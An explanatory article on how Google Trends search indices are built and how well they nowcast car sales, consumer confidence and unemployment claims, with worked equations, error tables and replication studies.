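# Google Trends search volume as a predictor of elections and short-term economic indicators

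## What does Google Trends measure, and what counts as a prediction?

Google Trends is a free online service that shows how popular a search is on Google, by date and by place. It launched in 2006, with data going back to the start of 2004. A user types in a word, chooses a country and a period, and gets a graph of the word's popularity on a scale from 0 to 100. *Google search data for psychological scientists* (Moon and Barlev, 2026) puts Google's share of the world's internet searches at more than 90%, so the graph covers a large part of what people look up online. Journalists use it to see what the public is curious about. Since 2009, economists and political scientists have also tried to use it for purposes such as estimating unemployment early and predicting who will win an election.

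Both of those uses depend on what the number between 0 and 100 is. It is not a count of searches.

### How Google builds the index

Google starts from a sample of its searches, because the full record would take too long to process. From the sample it works out a share: the searches for a term in some place and period, divided by all searches in that place and period. Shimshoni, Efron and Matias (2009), in *On the Predictability of Search Trends*, call this the query share. Google then looks for the largest share in the period on the graph, sets that point to 100, and expresses every other point as a percentage of it, rounded to a whole number:

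index = 100 × (share in this week ÷ largest share in the period)

In an invented example, people in one state make 100,000 searches in week one, and 200 of them, or 0.2%, contain the words "unemployment office". In week two they make 200,000 searches, and 300 of them, or 0.15%, contain those words. The number of searches for the unemployment office has risen by half, but the index has dropped from 100 to 75. A reader who took the index for a count would wrongly conclude that fewer people were looking for the office. Google News Initiative's *Google Trends*, a lesson for journalists, also warns against reading a falling line as a fall in the number of searches. Similarly, a sporting event that sets off millions of extra searches lowers the index of everything unrelated to it.

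A month's index value can also change when the peak moves. Hal Varian, for many years Google's chief economist, gives an example in *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?* If the underlying values for two months are 1,000 and 2,000, the index shows 50 and 100. If the third month comes in at 3,000, the first two become 33 and 67. The ratios between months stay the same, apart from rounding, but an index value means very little without the period it was calculated over.

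A comparison of two candidates needs both in the same Google Trends request, because Google scales each graph to peak at 100. Suppose one candidate's best week takes 2% of all searches and a rival's takes 0.1%. On separate graphs, both peak at 100. On a shared graph, the rival peaks at 5, and since Google rounds to whole numbers, the data for the rival's entire campaign can only take values from 0 to 5, which may be too coarse to analyse.

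The index is designed to remove differences in state size. If a small state has 1,000 searches for a candidate out of 1 million, and a large state has 10,000 out of 20 million, the small state has a tenth of the searches but scores 100 on the map, while the large one scores 50. These scores are useful for finding where a candidate takes up the largest share of the public's attention, but not where most of the interested people live. Weekly lines for two states have the same problem as lines for two candidates, since each has its own peak of 100 if the researcher downloads them separately.

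Google shows 0 whenever too few people searched for a term, and Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) point out in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* that it does not disclose the threshold. Zeros are therefore common for small states, short periods and obscure names, and a researcher could easily mistake them for a lack of interest. Small values also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to public interest, including sampling and the random noise that Google adds to protect privacy.

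Google says it excludes some searches from the index, including repeated searches by the same person over a short time and searches that its own AI features run internally. It also filters out queries with apostrophes, which matters for anyone studying a candidate with a name like O'Rourke.

### Terms, topics and categories

The searches Google Trends counts depend on the term a researcher enters. A term matches queries that contain all its words, in any order and with other words included. In an example from Google's *Compare Trends search terms*, the term banana sandwich also matches "peanut butter sandwich with banana", unless the user puts the term in quotation marks. A term does not match misspellings, synonyms or plurals. It includes every meaning of the word, so the term Harris counts searches for anyone or anything with that name.

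A topic groups queries about one concept across spellings and languages, so searches for "Londres" count towards the topic London. Google advises using topics where they exist, and Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* tells users to compare topics only with topics and terms only with terms. Topics seem well suited to politicians with common or hard-to-spell names, but nobody outside Google can check them because, as Moon and Barlev note, the company does not say which queries make up a topic or how it combines them.

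Users can also filter a search term by category, for example to count searches for "jaguar" the animal and not the car maker. If they choose a category without a search term, the index covers every query that Google's software has assigned to that category. Economists have relied heavily on this option, which lets them follow the job market through the whole "Jobs" or "Welfare & Unemployment" category instead of guessing which words unemployed people will type.

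For most of its history, the Google Trends website compared at most five terms at a time. *Google Trends Lets You Compare 220% More Search Terms* (Search Engine Roundtable, August 2026) reported that the redesigned page now takes eight groups of up to 50 terms each, while the classic page still takes five groups of 25. Google adds together the searches for all terms in a group, which helps with rare queries that would each show up as zero on their own.

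### Getting the data

Anyone can download the data behind a Google Trends graph from the website. Two free packages, pytrends and gtrendsR, automate this, but Google does not support them. Google has also offered an older programming interface to researchers who apply and describe their project. Researchers who use it may not share the data, which makes it hard for others to check their results.

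On 24 July 2025 Google (2025) released an early test version of an official programming interface, or API. In August 2026 it was still a test, and people had to apply for access. Few have been given it. When Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) wrote *GoogleTrendArchive*, they had no access and were still collecting Google's lists of trending searches with their own program.

The new interface scales its numbers the same way in every request. In Varian's example, the first two months would keep their values after the record third month was added. A researcher who follows a term over time can fetch only the latest weeks and join them to the old ones, and can compare dozens of terms without putting them all on one graph. The numbers are still shares, so the unemployment office in the invented example above would lose a quarter of its search interest here too.

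The interface also covers only a rolling 1,800 days, ending two days before the request. In December 2026, the data start around the beginning of 2022, so they include only one presidential election and miss the 2008 recession and the 2020 layoffs. For longer periods, researchers still need the website, which scales its values to a peak that can change between requests.

### Why searches might predict anything

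People often look something up before they do it. Someone who has lost a job searches for how to file a claim, and someone who means to sell a house searches for an agent. Wu and Brynjolfsson, in *How Google Searches Foreshadow Housing Prices and Sales*, argue that a search is often a more honest signal than a survey answer or a move in a negotiation, because the searcher is not bargaining with anyone. That seems right for interest in a subject, but searches show less clearly whether the interest is favorable, since people also look up candidates they dislike.

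The other reason is that search data are ready within days, while official statistics take longer. The US Census Bureau publishes its first figure for sales at motor vehicle and parts dealers two weeks after the month ends. Choi and Varian (2011), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, used searches from the first full week of the month, so they could have an estimate four to six weeks before the official one. For visitors to Hong Kong, where the figures take a month to appear, they put the lead at about six weeks. Search data save much less time for initial claims, the weekly number of Americans who file a new claim for unemployment benefits, because the Department of Labor publishes each week's number the following Thursday.

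These leads run from the searches to the date the statistics are published. Most of the car sales happen within three or four weeks of the searches, and the rest of the lead is the time statisticians take to publish the figures.

### Nowcasts, forecasts and correlations found afterwards

A nowcast is an estimate of a present or very recent figure that nobody has published yet, while a forecast is a statement about a future value or event. Varian and Choi (2009) offered nowcasts in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, an early blog post on the subject: "let us lower the bar and just try to predict the present." In the longer paper, they say that June's searches may help to estimate June's car sales, and leave it to others to test whether those searches help to predict July's sales.

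Search volume may sometimes predict later events. The review *Searching Choices* describes work in which it predicted films' opening weekends, video games' first-month sales and songs' chart positions. People read about these products for a while before spending money on them. However, a good nowcast is not evidence of a good forecast, though many articles call both "predictions".

Election predictions are forecasts. Officials count the votes within days, so there is hardly any publication delay for search data to make up for, and an estimate is useful only before the polls close. There are also very few elections to learn from, because the search data begin in 2004 and cover six US presidential elections, compared with more than 270 months of economic statistics.

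A correlation found afterwards is neither a nowcast nor a forecast. Google Trends offers hundreds of categories and any number of search terms, so some series will move in step with almost any short run of past figures. Choi and Varian used a statistical procedure to pick the search categories that best tracked an Australian index of consumer confidence, and one of those selected was "Crime & Justice". They had no explanation for the link and wrote that there was no way to know whether it would last. Testing such a link requires writing down the rule and then waiting for new data, or at least trying the rule on data that played no part in choosing it.

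### How to tell whether searches helped

An accurate search-based estimate adds nothing if a simpler guess, called the baseline model, would have been as accurate. The baseline is often last month's value for a monthly statistic, and could be incumbency or the polls for an election. Varian recommends building the best possible model without search data, then adding the search data and checking whether the errors shrink. Most careful studies follow some form of this procedure.

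Suppose an official figure was 100 last month and takes the following values over the next four months.

| Month | Official figure | Baseline: last month's value | Error | Estimate with searches | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 100 | 2 | 105 | 3 |
| 2 | 106 | 102 | 4 | 105 | 1 |
| 3 | 108 | 106 | 2 | 107 | 1 |
| 4 | 104 | 108 | 4 | 105 | 1 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, whether too high or too low. For the baseline it is (2 + 4 + 2 + 4) ÷ 4 = 3. With searches it is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.5. Adding searches halves the error, although it makes the first month's forecast worse. Real gains are usually smaller, and they can be negative. When Djorno and colleagues forecast US flu hospitalizations, adding raw search data made the forecasts worse.

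R-squared measures how much of the variation in a figure a model accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In the table, the official figures average 105. Their squared distances from that average add up to 9 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 20, and the squared errors of the search-based estimates add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so R-squared is 1 − 12/20, or 0.4.

A model that includes search data can have a high R-squared even when the searches don't improve its predictions. Choi and Varian fitted a model of initial unemployment claims that used only the previous week's number, and its R-squared was 0.961. Adding two search categories raised that to 0.962. When they estimated later weeks not used to fit the model, adding the categories raised the mean absolute error from 3.37% to 3.68%.

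That last step is an out-of-sample test, which uses data that played no part in building the model. One way to run it is to hold back the end of the record. Shimshoni and colleagues did this to predict search volumes themselves. They fitted a model to the months up to July 2008, used it to project the next twelve, and compared the projections with the actual search volumes. About 54% of the 10,000 most popular American queries met their standard for being predictable. Another way is to move through the record month by month, refitting the model each time on earlier months only, which is closer to how a forecaster works.

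Even then, later information can leak into the forecast, which researchers call look-ahead. A common source is smoothing, where an analyst adjusts each week's search volume using the weeks before and after it, including weeks that had not happened yet. Choosing search terms using later data can also cause look-ahead. For car sales, Choi and Varian correctly refitted their model each month, but they had picked its two search categories, "Trucks & SUVs" and "Automotive Insurance", because these fitted well over the whole period from 2004 to 2011, which a forecaster in 2006 could not have known.

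## How can searches improve an estimate of this month's economy?

Most economic statistics change slowly, so last month's figure is already a decent estimate of this month's. Choi and Varian start from that estimate and use searches to correct it. Their method needs only a short equation. They first described it in 2009 and simplified it for a journal article in 2012.

### The equation

For monthly car sales, the equation has this form:

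y(t) = a + b₁ × y(t−1) + b₁₂ × y(t−12) + c × x(t) + e(t)

- y(t) is the logarithm of sales in month t, the month the researcher wants to estimate.
- y(t−1) is the logarithm of sales one month earlier. It carries the recent level of sales.
- y(t−12) is the logarithm of sales in the same month a year earlier. It carries the season, since people buy more cars at some times of year than at others.
- x(t) is the search index for a related category in month t. The car equation has two such terms, one for "Trucks & SUVs" and one for "Automotive Insurance".
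- a, b₁, b₁₂ and c are fixed numbers. A regression picks the values that make the equation fit past months as closely as possible.
- e(t) is the error, the part of the month's sales that the other terms leave unexplained.

Logarithms make errors comparable across good and bad years. If the logarithms of two sales figures differ by 0.05, the figures themselves differ by about 5%, whether dealers are selling $50 billion a month or $80 billion.

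The baseline model is the same equation without the search-volume variable. Economists call it a seasonal autoregressive model because it predicts a series from its own past values.

Choi and Varian compare the two equations out of sample, refitting both for each month using only earlier data. The earliest estimates are based on very little data, since only 17 months of search data were available for the first one, June 2005.

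The lead of four to six weeks that Choi and Varian give for car sales would be about four weeks in practice, because the equation for June also uses May's sales, which the Census Bureau publishes in the middle of June. A forecaster would also have had only the first version of May's figure, while the test uses a series downloaded years later, after any revisions.

### An invented month

Suppose dealers sold $60 billion of vehicles and parts in May, and $70 billion in June of last year. The regression has set b₁ to 0.6 and b₁₂ to 0.4, which is close to what Choi and Varian found, and a to zero. The natural logarithms of 60 and 70 are 4.094 and 4.248, so the baseline estimate for this June is

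0.6 × 4.094 + 0.4 × 4.248 = 4.156

which is the logarithm of 63.8. Without searches, the estimate is $63.8 billion.

In the first full week of June, the search index for trucks and SUVs is 10 points above its usual level, and its coefficient, c, is 0.005. The index therefore adds 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, which brings the total to 4.206, or $67.1 billion.

In mid-July the Census Bureau reports $66 billion, whose logarithm is 4.190. The baseline missed by 0.034, or about 3.4%, and the estimate with searches by 0.016, or about 1.6%. The correction can also make the estimate worse, because searches can jump when people search without buying. If the bureau had reported $63 billion, the baseline would have missed by 1.3% and the estimate with searches by 6.3%.

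The example keeps b₁ and b₁₂ the same in both equations, but adding searches to a real regression changes all the weights. In Choi and Varian's car data, the weight on the same month a year earlier rose from 0.30 to 0.43.

### Cars, benefit claims, confidence and travel

Choi and Varian tried the method on four statistics and tested it out of sample on three. The table gives the mean absolute error in per cent. The recession columns cover December 2007 to June 2009.

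| Statistic | Without searches | With searches | Recession, without | Recession, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car and parts sales | 6.34 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 6.96 |
| US initial claims | 3.37 | 3.68 | 3.98 | 3.44 |
| Australian consumer confidence | 3.63 | 3.29 | not given | not given |

For car sales, adding searches to the equation cut the error by about 11% overall and 21% in the recession. The recession covered only a quarter of the months tested but, based on the averages in the table, accounted for about 70% of the total reduction in error. In the remaining months, the error fell only from roughly 5.5% to 5.2%. It makes sense that searches help more in a recession, because when sales collapse, last month's figure and last year's are both too high, and searches are the only part of the equation that comes from the current month.

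Sales were higher when people searched more for trucks and SUVs, and lower when they searched more for car insurance, with the other terms in the model held fixed. Choi and Varian do not explain the link with car insurance. They found these two search categories through what they call "a little experimentation", and they do not say how many others they tried.

Initial claims are a harder test. The series is weekly and already seasonally adjusted, so the baseline uses only the previous week's figure, which has a weight of 0.98 in the regression. The best simple guess for this week's claims is almost exactly last week's claims, which leaves little for searches to explain. Adding search data increased the error over the whole test period, by 5.95% according to Choi and Varian, although the two average errors they report give about 9%.

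Adding searches reduced the error in estimating claims by 13.6% during the recession. Since it increased the average error over the whole period, it must have increased the error outside the recession by more than that average. Choi and Varian found that the baseline did better immediately after the recession. One possible reason is that people who are still out of work keep searching for jobs and benefits after new layoffs slow, though Choi and Varian did not test this.

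Choi and Varian put most emphasis on turning points, when a rising series starts to fall or a falling one starts to rise. Looking back at the finished series, they identified four in the claims data between 2009 and 2011. Searches reduced the error around all four, by 22% in spring 2009, 12% the following winter, less than 1% in July 2010 and 3% in early 2011. A forecaster would find this hard to use, because someone working in March 2009 did not know that a turning point was under way and so could not tell that it was a good time to trust the searches.

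Whether searches appear to improve an estimate can depend on the test period. In slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Choi and Varian report that using search data cut the error in estimates of initial claims for unemployment benefits by 15.74%. Their test covered 24 weeks, from January to June 2009, almost all during the recession.

Search data cut the error by about 9% in estimates of Australian consumer confidence, a survey measure of how people feel about the economy. The predictors included searches for hybrid and alternative vehicles, which jumped in spring 2008, probably because oil had become expensive. But Choi and Varian selected the search categories using data from the whole period, so some of the 9% may come from information a forecaster would not have had at the time.

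The travel example is the least informative. Choi and Varian estimated monthly visitors to Hong Kong from nine countries, using searches about Hong Kong in the first two weeks of the month. The equations had an average R-squared of 0.73, excluding Japan, where the fit was poor. Choi and Varian calculated this from the same months they used to fit the equations, and they report no baseline without searches. The equations also used visitor numbers from the previous month and the previous year, which may account for most of the fit.

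The article concludes that models with relevant search data "tend to outperform" models without it by 5% to 20%. That range is generous, since over the full test periods adding search data improved performance by 11% in one case and 9% in another, and worsened it by 9% in a third.

### Repeating the car sales study

Coupé (2018), in *Replicating "Predicting the present with Google trends"*, repeated the car sales example in several ways. Coupé first ran Choi and Varian's own code on their data and reproduced their numbers exactly. Coupé then downloaded the sales and search data for the same period again. The weights differed slightly, as expected when Google draws a new sample, but the conclusion was the same.

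Coupé then extended the data to July 2017 and tried the same equation on car sales in New Zealand. The table shows the adjusted R-squared, which is R-squared with a deduction for each extra term in the equation.

| Data | Without searches | With searches |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Varian's US data, 2004–2011 | 0.711 | 0.808 |
| New US download, 2004–2011 | 0.714 | 0.783 |
| US, 2004–2017 | 0.847 | 0.864 |
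| New Zealand, 2004–2011 | 0.482 | 0.528 |
| New Zealand, 2004–2017 | 0.767 | 0.772 |

With six more years of US data, searches added much less to the estimate. The weight on truck and SUV searches dropped from 0.95 to 0.34, so the link after 2011 must have been much weaker than before. In New Zealand from 2004 to 2011, neither search category had a statistically significant weight.

Coupé checked only the equations for cars, and only how well they fitted past data, so the replication does not show whether the out-of-sample gains persisted. It does make them look doubtful for later years, because searches that barely improve the fit rarely improve a forecast. Coupé guesses that the original result holds only in some places and periods. A small country may also have too few searches for the index to be reliable.

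The economist Simon van Norden had a more basic objection. In October 2016, van Norden downloaded the search index for unemployment and removed the seasonal pattern, as Choi and Varian had done. The result had essentially no correlation with their series. In *Big Data and Fake Forecasts*, van Norden suggested that Google had started to filter out the slow movements that follow the business cycle. If Google can change the past values of the index without notice, a model that worked in a test may not work on the data a forecaster downloads later.

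Varian replied by plotting the welfare and unemployment category as saved in 2011 against a 2017 download. After rescaling, the two lines were nearly the same, including the jump at the start of the recession. This is evidence against van Norden's explanation, since a filter of that kind would have flattened the jump. But Varian left the seasonal pattern in, while van Norden had removed it, and two series that share a strong seasonal pattern will look alike even when the rest differs. So the reply does not fully account for what van Norden found. Varian advises saving the search data at the time of the estimate, and no longer removes the seasonal pattern from searches beforehand, preferring to adjust the final estimate.

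### More categories than months

Choi and Varian mostly chose their search categories by judgement, which is difficult when Google offers hundreds of categories and millions of queries. The search data cover only about a hundred months, and a regression with that many weights can match every past month perfectly, noise included, and then predict badly. Picking the queries with the highest correlations does not solve this. When Choi and Varian searched for queries that had moved with the US unemployment rate, the best matches included "austin pets alive" and "hacker news", both with correlations above 0.95.

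Scott and Varian (2015), in *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series*, offer a method that chooses among the categories automatically. Its equation looks like this:

y(t) = level(t) + season(t) + β₁ × x₁(t) + β₂ × x₂(t) + … + e(t)

There is one x for each search category and one β for its weight. The method has three parts.

The first part estimates the trend and season without any searches. Choi and Varian gave last month and last year fixed weights. Here the series has a level that changes every month, by an amount called the slope, and the slope itself can drift:

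level(t) = level(t−1) + slope(t−1) + a random change

slope(t) = slope(t−1) + a random change

A calculation called the Kalman filter updates the level and slope whenever a new official figure arrives. For example, if the model estimates the level at 100 and the official figure is 104, the filter might raise the level to 102 and treat the other 2 points as noise. The filter moves the level less if the series has been noisy in the past.

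The second part determines which searches to include. Scott and Varian use a "spike and slab" prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is an assumption about how likely different values are before seeing the data. The spike is a large probability that a category's weight is exactly zero, and the slab is a wide range of values the weight could take otherwise. If an analyst expects about 5 of 151 categories to matter, each category starts with a 3.3% chance (5/151) of being in the equation. The data then raise or lower that chance. A category has to improve the fit a lot to overcome this low starting chance, so most weights stay at zero.

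Many different sets of categories may still fit about equally well. The third part draws thousands of equations at random, favoring the more probable ones, and averages their estimates instead of choosing one set. If half of the equations give 80 for this month's figure and half give 84, the method gives 82. The share of equations that contain a category shows how strongly the data support it.

Scott and Varian applied this method to the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, with 151 search categories and 100 months of data. "Financial Planning" appeared in almost every equation. "Investing" was the next most common, and usually had a negative weight, so people searched more for stocks and gold prices when sentiment was low. "Search Engines" was also a good predictor, though they could only speculate about why. The mean absolute error was 4.5%, compared with 5.2% for a baseline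 that used only the previous month's value.

The 14% improvement overstates what searches contributed. Scott and Varian fitted the weights to the entire period, so their estimate for a month in 2006 used data up to 2012. Their model also handled the trend better than the baseline did, so the 14% reflects both that change and the addition of searches.

Niesert, Oorschot and colleagues (2019), in *Can Google Search Data Help Predict Macroeconomic Series?*, measured what searches added by comparing Scott and Varian's model with the same model without searches. When they fitted the model to the whole period, as Scott and Varian had, search categories reduced the error for US consumer confidence by only 3% to 4%. In an out-of-sample test on the 50 months from September 2012 to December 2016, searches changed the US error by less than 1%, and whether it rose or fell depended on the technique used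 to select categories. In Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan, searches made the estimates of consumer confidence worse. Searches did not consistently improve estimates of consumer prices either, but they did improve estimates of unemployment in most of the five countries.

Niesert and colleagues' explanation is that people know when they have lost a job, or are about to, and search for specific things as a result. Few people know this month's inflation rate, and feeling less confident about the economy doesn't lead to any obvious search. Their result makes Choi and Varian's 9% gain for Australian confidence look less solid.

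The selection method seems good at discarding coincidences. Scott and Varian used Google Correlate, a tool that listed the queries most similar to a given series, to find matches for monthly FBI background checks on gun buyers. The ten best matches included "bread" and "baking", because hunting season starts around Thanksgiving in many states. Scott and Varian's model already had a seasonal term, so such queries added little. The model selected "gun stores", which had ranked only 36th, and the error within the fitted period fell by more than half. Given all 585 Google categories and 107 months of data, the model included "Hunting & Shooting" in 97% of the equations and the next most common category in 9%.

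Setting most weights to exactly zero suits a statistic that depends on a few kinds of search, but it may discard useful information if many searches each matter a little. *Nowcasting growth using Google Trends data* (2023) describes a later version with a different prior and finds it markedly more accurate in the latter case.

*Nowcasting with Google Trends* (Varian, 2023) looks back on the 2012 article, which by then had more than 3,000 citations, and presents later tools and examples. Slides for a talk of the same title (Varian, 2022) compare three models of initial claims: one without searches, one with many queries, and one with only a dozen queries about unemployment, such as "unemployment filing". All three did equally well until a recession hit, after which both models with searches did better.

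This claim is narrower than the 5% to 20% in the original article, and better supported. It fits the car sales results, where the gain outside the recession was small, but it is hard to test further because the search data include very few recessions. Varian recommends using categories where possible, since people may stop typing a particular phrase but will probably keep searching for the same kind of thing.

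### Films, games and songs

Sharad Goel and four colleagues at Yahoo used search volume to forecast films' opening weekends, video games' first-month sales and songs' chart positions days or weeks ahead. They published the study in 2010, and *What Can Search Predict?* (Goel, 2009) summarizes it.

Searches on their own predicted all three outcomes. This is more impressive than a good fit to a monthly statistic, because an unreleased film has no sales from the previous month to extrapolate from. But Goel and colleagues also built baseline models from other public data about the products, and these often predicted the outcomes better than searches did. Combining the two was generally only modestly better than using the baseline alone.

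Goel makes the same point about flu. Flu searches had a correlation of about 0.95 with the number of cases, which drew a lot of attention, but simple statistical models did about as well or better. Goel compares this to correctly predicting clouds 97% of the time in Cold Bay, Alaska, which has only ten sunny days a year.

Choi and Varian agree that searches may not improve predictions dramatically, but say the gains they typically find are large enough to matter economically. Even a slightly better estimate a few weeks early could be useful to a central bank, and a newspaper report that Coupé cites says the Bank of England and the Bank of Israel have used search data in some of their forecasts. Goel thinks the main advantages of search data are that they are cheap, immediate and available for almost any subject. They are therefore most useful where a good baseline is difficult to build. US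 car sales and benefit claims have long official records, so building a good baseline for them is not difficult.

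## Do job-related searches predict unemployment?

Unemployment should be one of the easiest economic statistics to estimate from searches, because people who lose their jobs have an urgent reason to look up how to claim benefits or who is hiring. The official unemployment rate, the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one, is slow to show a change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures it for a single week each month, usually the one containing the 12th, and publishes it three to four weeks later. Layoffs that begin on 20 March therefore first appear in the report published in early May.

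The results by country from Niesert and colleagues also suggest that searches can help predict unemployment, since they helped to estimate it more often than any other statistic. But "job-related searches" include searches by people doing quite different things.

### Looking for benefits and looking for work

A search for "file for unemployment" probably comes from someone who has just lost a job or expects to. Searches for vacancies come from a much larger group, because people with jobs also look for better ones. An increase in these searches can therefore mean that people are losing work or that they feel confident enough to leave it. In late 2022, many Americans were switching jobs and unemployment was close to its lowest in decades. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that people searched for jobs on the site about as much in April 2026 as in late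 2022, although unemployment was higher. Job searches also rise every January, which Indeed Hiring Lab attributes to New Year's resolutions.

Searches for "unemployment" alone are harder to interpret than searches about benefits, because the person typing the word might have been laid off or might have just watched a news report about the economy. *Initial UI Claims and Google Trends in the Post-Pandemic Era* (2023), a post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, points out that media coverage of a recession can by itself increase such searches. This is a serious problem for forecasters because the coverage is heaviest when they most need a good estimate.

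Longer queries may help predict unemployment. *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* (2020) estimates initial unemployment claims from the 25 queries that Google listed as most correlated with "unemployment". Twelve are general, such as "unemployment office", and thirteen name a state, such as "California unemployment". Each state runs its own benefits system, so a person who adds the state's name is more likely to want to file. Google produced the list in January 2018, so testing these queries on earlier years would introduce some look-ahead bias.

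### Forecasting the unemployment rate

*Google's MIDAS Touch*, an article on British unemployment, reports that Askitas and Zimmermann's 2009 study of Germany found that searches correlated strongly with monthly unemployment and could improve a statistical model of it. Later work on Italy's quarterly unemployment also found that searches improved out-of-sample forecasts. For Britain, McLaren and Shanbhogue compared simple models based on past values with the same models plus search data, and suggested that searches may contain information that surveys miss.

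D'Amuri and Marcucci (2017), in *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting US unemployment*, forecast the monthly US unemployment rate in future months, whereas Choi and Varian estimated it for the current month. They tested an index of Google job searches against other indicators that economists use, including initial unemployment claims, surveys of consumers and employers, and measures of uncertainty about economic policy. In out-of-sample tests, the models that included searches were more accurate than most of the others, and their advantage grew for forecasts further ahead.

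The 2012 version, *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting unemployment*, also compared the search models with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly collection of economists' predictions. The search models did better, which is more impressive than beating a simple equation because professional forecasters can use any information, including initial claims. The search models also did better in most individual states, and in test periods that started before, during and after the recession of 2007–2009.

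Other researchers are less positive. *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches*, from the Finnish research institute ETLA, finds that searches improve predictions of US unemployment only modestly, only in the short term, and only in some periods. Different search terms gave the same result. *Short-term forecasting of the US unemployment rate*, by Maas, uses the keyword "unemployment" and also finds that searches are less useful at longer horizons.

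Part of this disagreement may come from how the researchers measure success. Suppose a baseline forecast misses by 0.2 percentage points one month ahead and by 1 point a year ahead, while a search model misses by 0.18 and 0.7. The search model's relative gain grows from 10% to 30%, although its forecasts become much worse. D'Amuri and Marcucci's finding concerns relative performance. The choice of searches may also matter. Someone who fears for their job may start looking for another one months before losing it, but will rarely look up benefits that early. The ETLA result counts against this explanation, since changing the search terms made little difference there.

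*In Search of a Job*, by Borup and Schütte, uses Google Trends to forecast employment, which is a different task from forecasting unemployment. In November 2026, the US lost 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4%. This can happen when people without work stop looking for it, because the BLS then no longer counts them as unemployed.

### Turning searches into a number of claims

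Initial unemployment claims are more directly related to Google searches than the unemployment rate is, because each claim follows from a person's decision to file. Searches can be only a few days ahead of the official figure, but that may matter in a crisis.

To predict unemployment claims from Google Trends, a forecaster first needs to know how many more people file when searches rise by a given amount. Daniel Aaronson and colleagues, economists at the Chicago Fed, estimated this from hurricanes. A hurricane destroys jobs suddenly in one state, and people there mostly search for unemployment because they need to file a claim. The method compares searches and claims in that state with those in the whole country for six months before and after the storm. News that makes people everywhere curious about unemployment raises searches in both the state and the country, so most of its effect cancels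 out.

The Chicago Fed reports that a 1% increase in searches was associated with an increase of about 1% in unemployment claims. If a state normally has 5,000 claims a week and its searches double relative to the rest of the country, the estimate is about 10,000 claims.

### March 2020

About 250,000 Americans filed new claims for unemployment insurance in the week ending 14 March 2020. The next week 2.9 million did, and two weeks after that 6.2 million did. The weekly high over the previous two decades had been just under 1 million. (These figures are not seasonally adjusted; the adjustment badly distorted claims that spring.) The previous week's number is normally an excellent guess at the current week's, but for the week ending 21 March it would have been 91% too low.

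Searches for how to file for unemployment benefits began to climb on Monday 16 March 2020, and the Chicago Fed found that they rose several days before claims did. On 23 March, *Forecasting Initial Unemployment Claims using Google Searches* (Williams, 2020) used search data to predict that claims for the week just ended would top 1.6 million, roughly twice the previous record. The official figure, released three days later, was 2.9 million, so the prediction was about 45% too low. Despite this large error, Williams had publicly forecast a record before the government reported one, and was much closer than anyone who relied on recent claims.

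Larson and Sinclair (2020), in *Nowcasting Unemployment Insurance Claims in the Time of COVID-19*, tested several methods over the ten weeks from mid-March to mid-May. Each estimate used only data available on the Thursday of the week in question, a full week before the official release. That included searches for "unemployment" up to the Monday. Their equation for each state was

claims = b₀ + b₁ × last week's searches + b₂ × searches in the first two days of this week

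with claims and searches both measured relative to mid-February. If a state had 4,000 claims in mid-February and the equation gives 12, the estimate is 48,000. Larson and Sinclair added up the states and then corrected the total by the equation's percentage error for the latest week with official data. They also ran a version with national searches and claims.

These models were compared with two kinds of baseline, one using only past claims and the other using the date on which each state declared a state of emergency. Washington declared one on 29 February and West Virginia on 16 March, so claims in the states that declared early could help predict claims in those that declared later. The table gives the errors as percentages.

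| Week ending | Claims first reported | Emergency dates | Searches | Past claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0.25 million | at least 10 | at least 10 | at least 10 |
| 21 March | 2.92 million | 80–90 | 80–90 | 80–90 |
| 28 March | 6.02 million | 27 | 37 national, at least 50 by state | at least 50 |
| 4 April | 6.21 million | 4 | at least 22 | at least 22 |
| 25 April to 16 May | 3.50 falling to 2.17 million | about 10–15 | about 10–15 by state | 1–6 |

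Searches hardly helped predict claims in the week of the jump. Larson and Sinclair's models missed by nearly twice as much as Williams's, probably because of timing. Their estimate for that week included searches only up to Monday 16 March, the day the increase began, while Williams wrote after the week had ended. There were also few unusual weeks in the models' data from which to estimate how claims respond to searches, and the state version started only in February 2020.

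A week later, the national search model predicted claims clearly better than past claims did, with an error of 37% compared with at least 50%. Choi and Varian reported this kind of advantage around turning points. The advantage had disappeared by late April, when claims were falling steadily and the previous weeks' figures predicted them best.

The model using emergency dates predicted claims better than the one using searches in the two weeks when claims peaked, and the difference over the whole test was statistically significant. Adding searches to the emergency-date model made little difference, so the list of 52 dates already provided most of what searches contributed. I would not count this too heavily against the search models, though.

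Larson and Sinclair finished the first version of their paper in June 2020, when they already knew that claims had surged after the declarations, whereas Williams and others were using searches in March. Brave and colleagues at the Chicago Fed still cite Aaronson's work as evidence that searches improve short-term forecasts of claims.

The link between searches and claims also became harder to interpret that spring. Congress created a separate benefit, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, for people such as the self-employed who did not qualify for the usual one. Searches about how to apply for it raised search volume but not the state claims that Larson and Sinclair were estimating. *Coronavirus effects on the U.S. unemployment* finds that searches for "coronavirus" account for most of the March spike in searches for "unemployment". This may mean that constant news coverage made people curious,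 or that they were losing their jobs because of the virus, and search data alone cannot separate the two. The hurricane method has the same weakness, since its conversion rate comes from local disasters and the pandemic hit every state at once.

### After the pandemic

Millions of people learned how to file for unemployment benefits in 2020, and might have searched differently the next time. The Chicago Fed checked this using Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022. The conversion rate was again about 1, within the range for Katrina, Sandy and Harvey. One storm is limited evidence, but it suggests that searches still tracked claims after the pandemic.

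For a while, searches may even have tracked unemployment better than claims did. From October 2022, claims rose considerably more than searches, and then the gap gradually closed as claims fell. Fraudulent claims in Massachusetts had inflated the national count, and people who file fraudulent claims are presumably less likely to search for "unemployment" than people who have lost their jobs.

### The Chicago Fed's unemployment estimate

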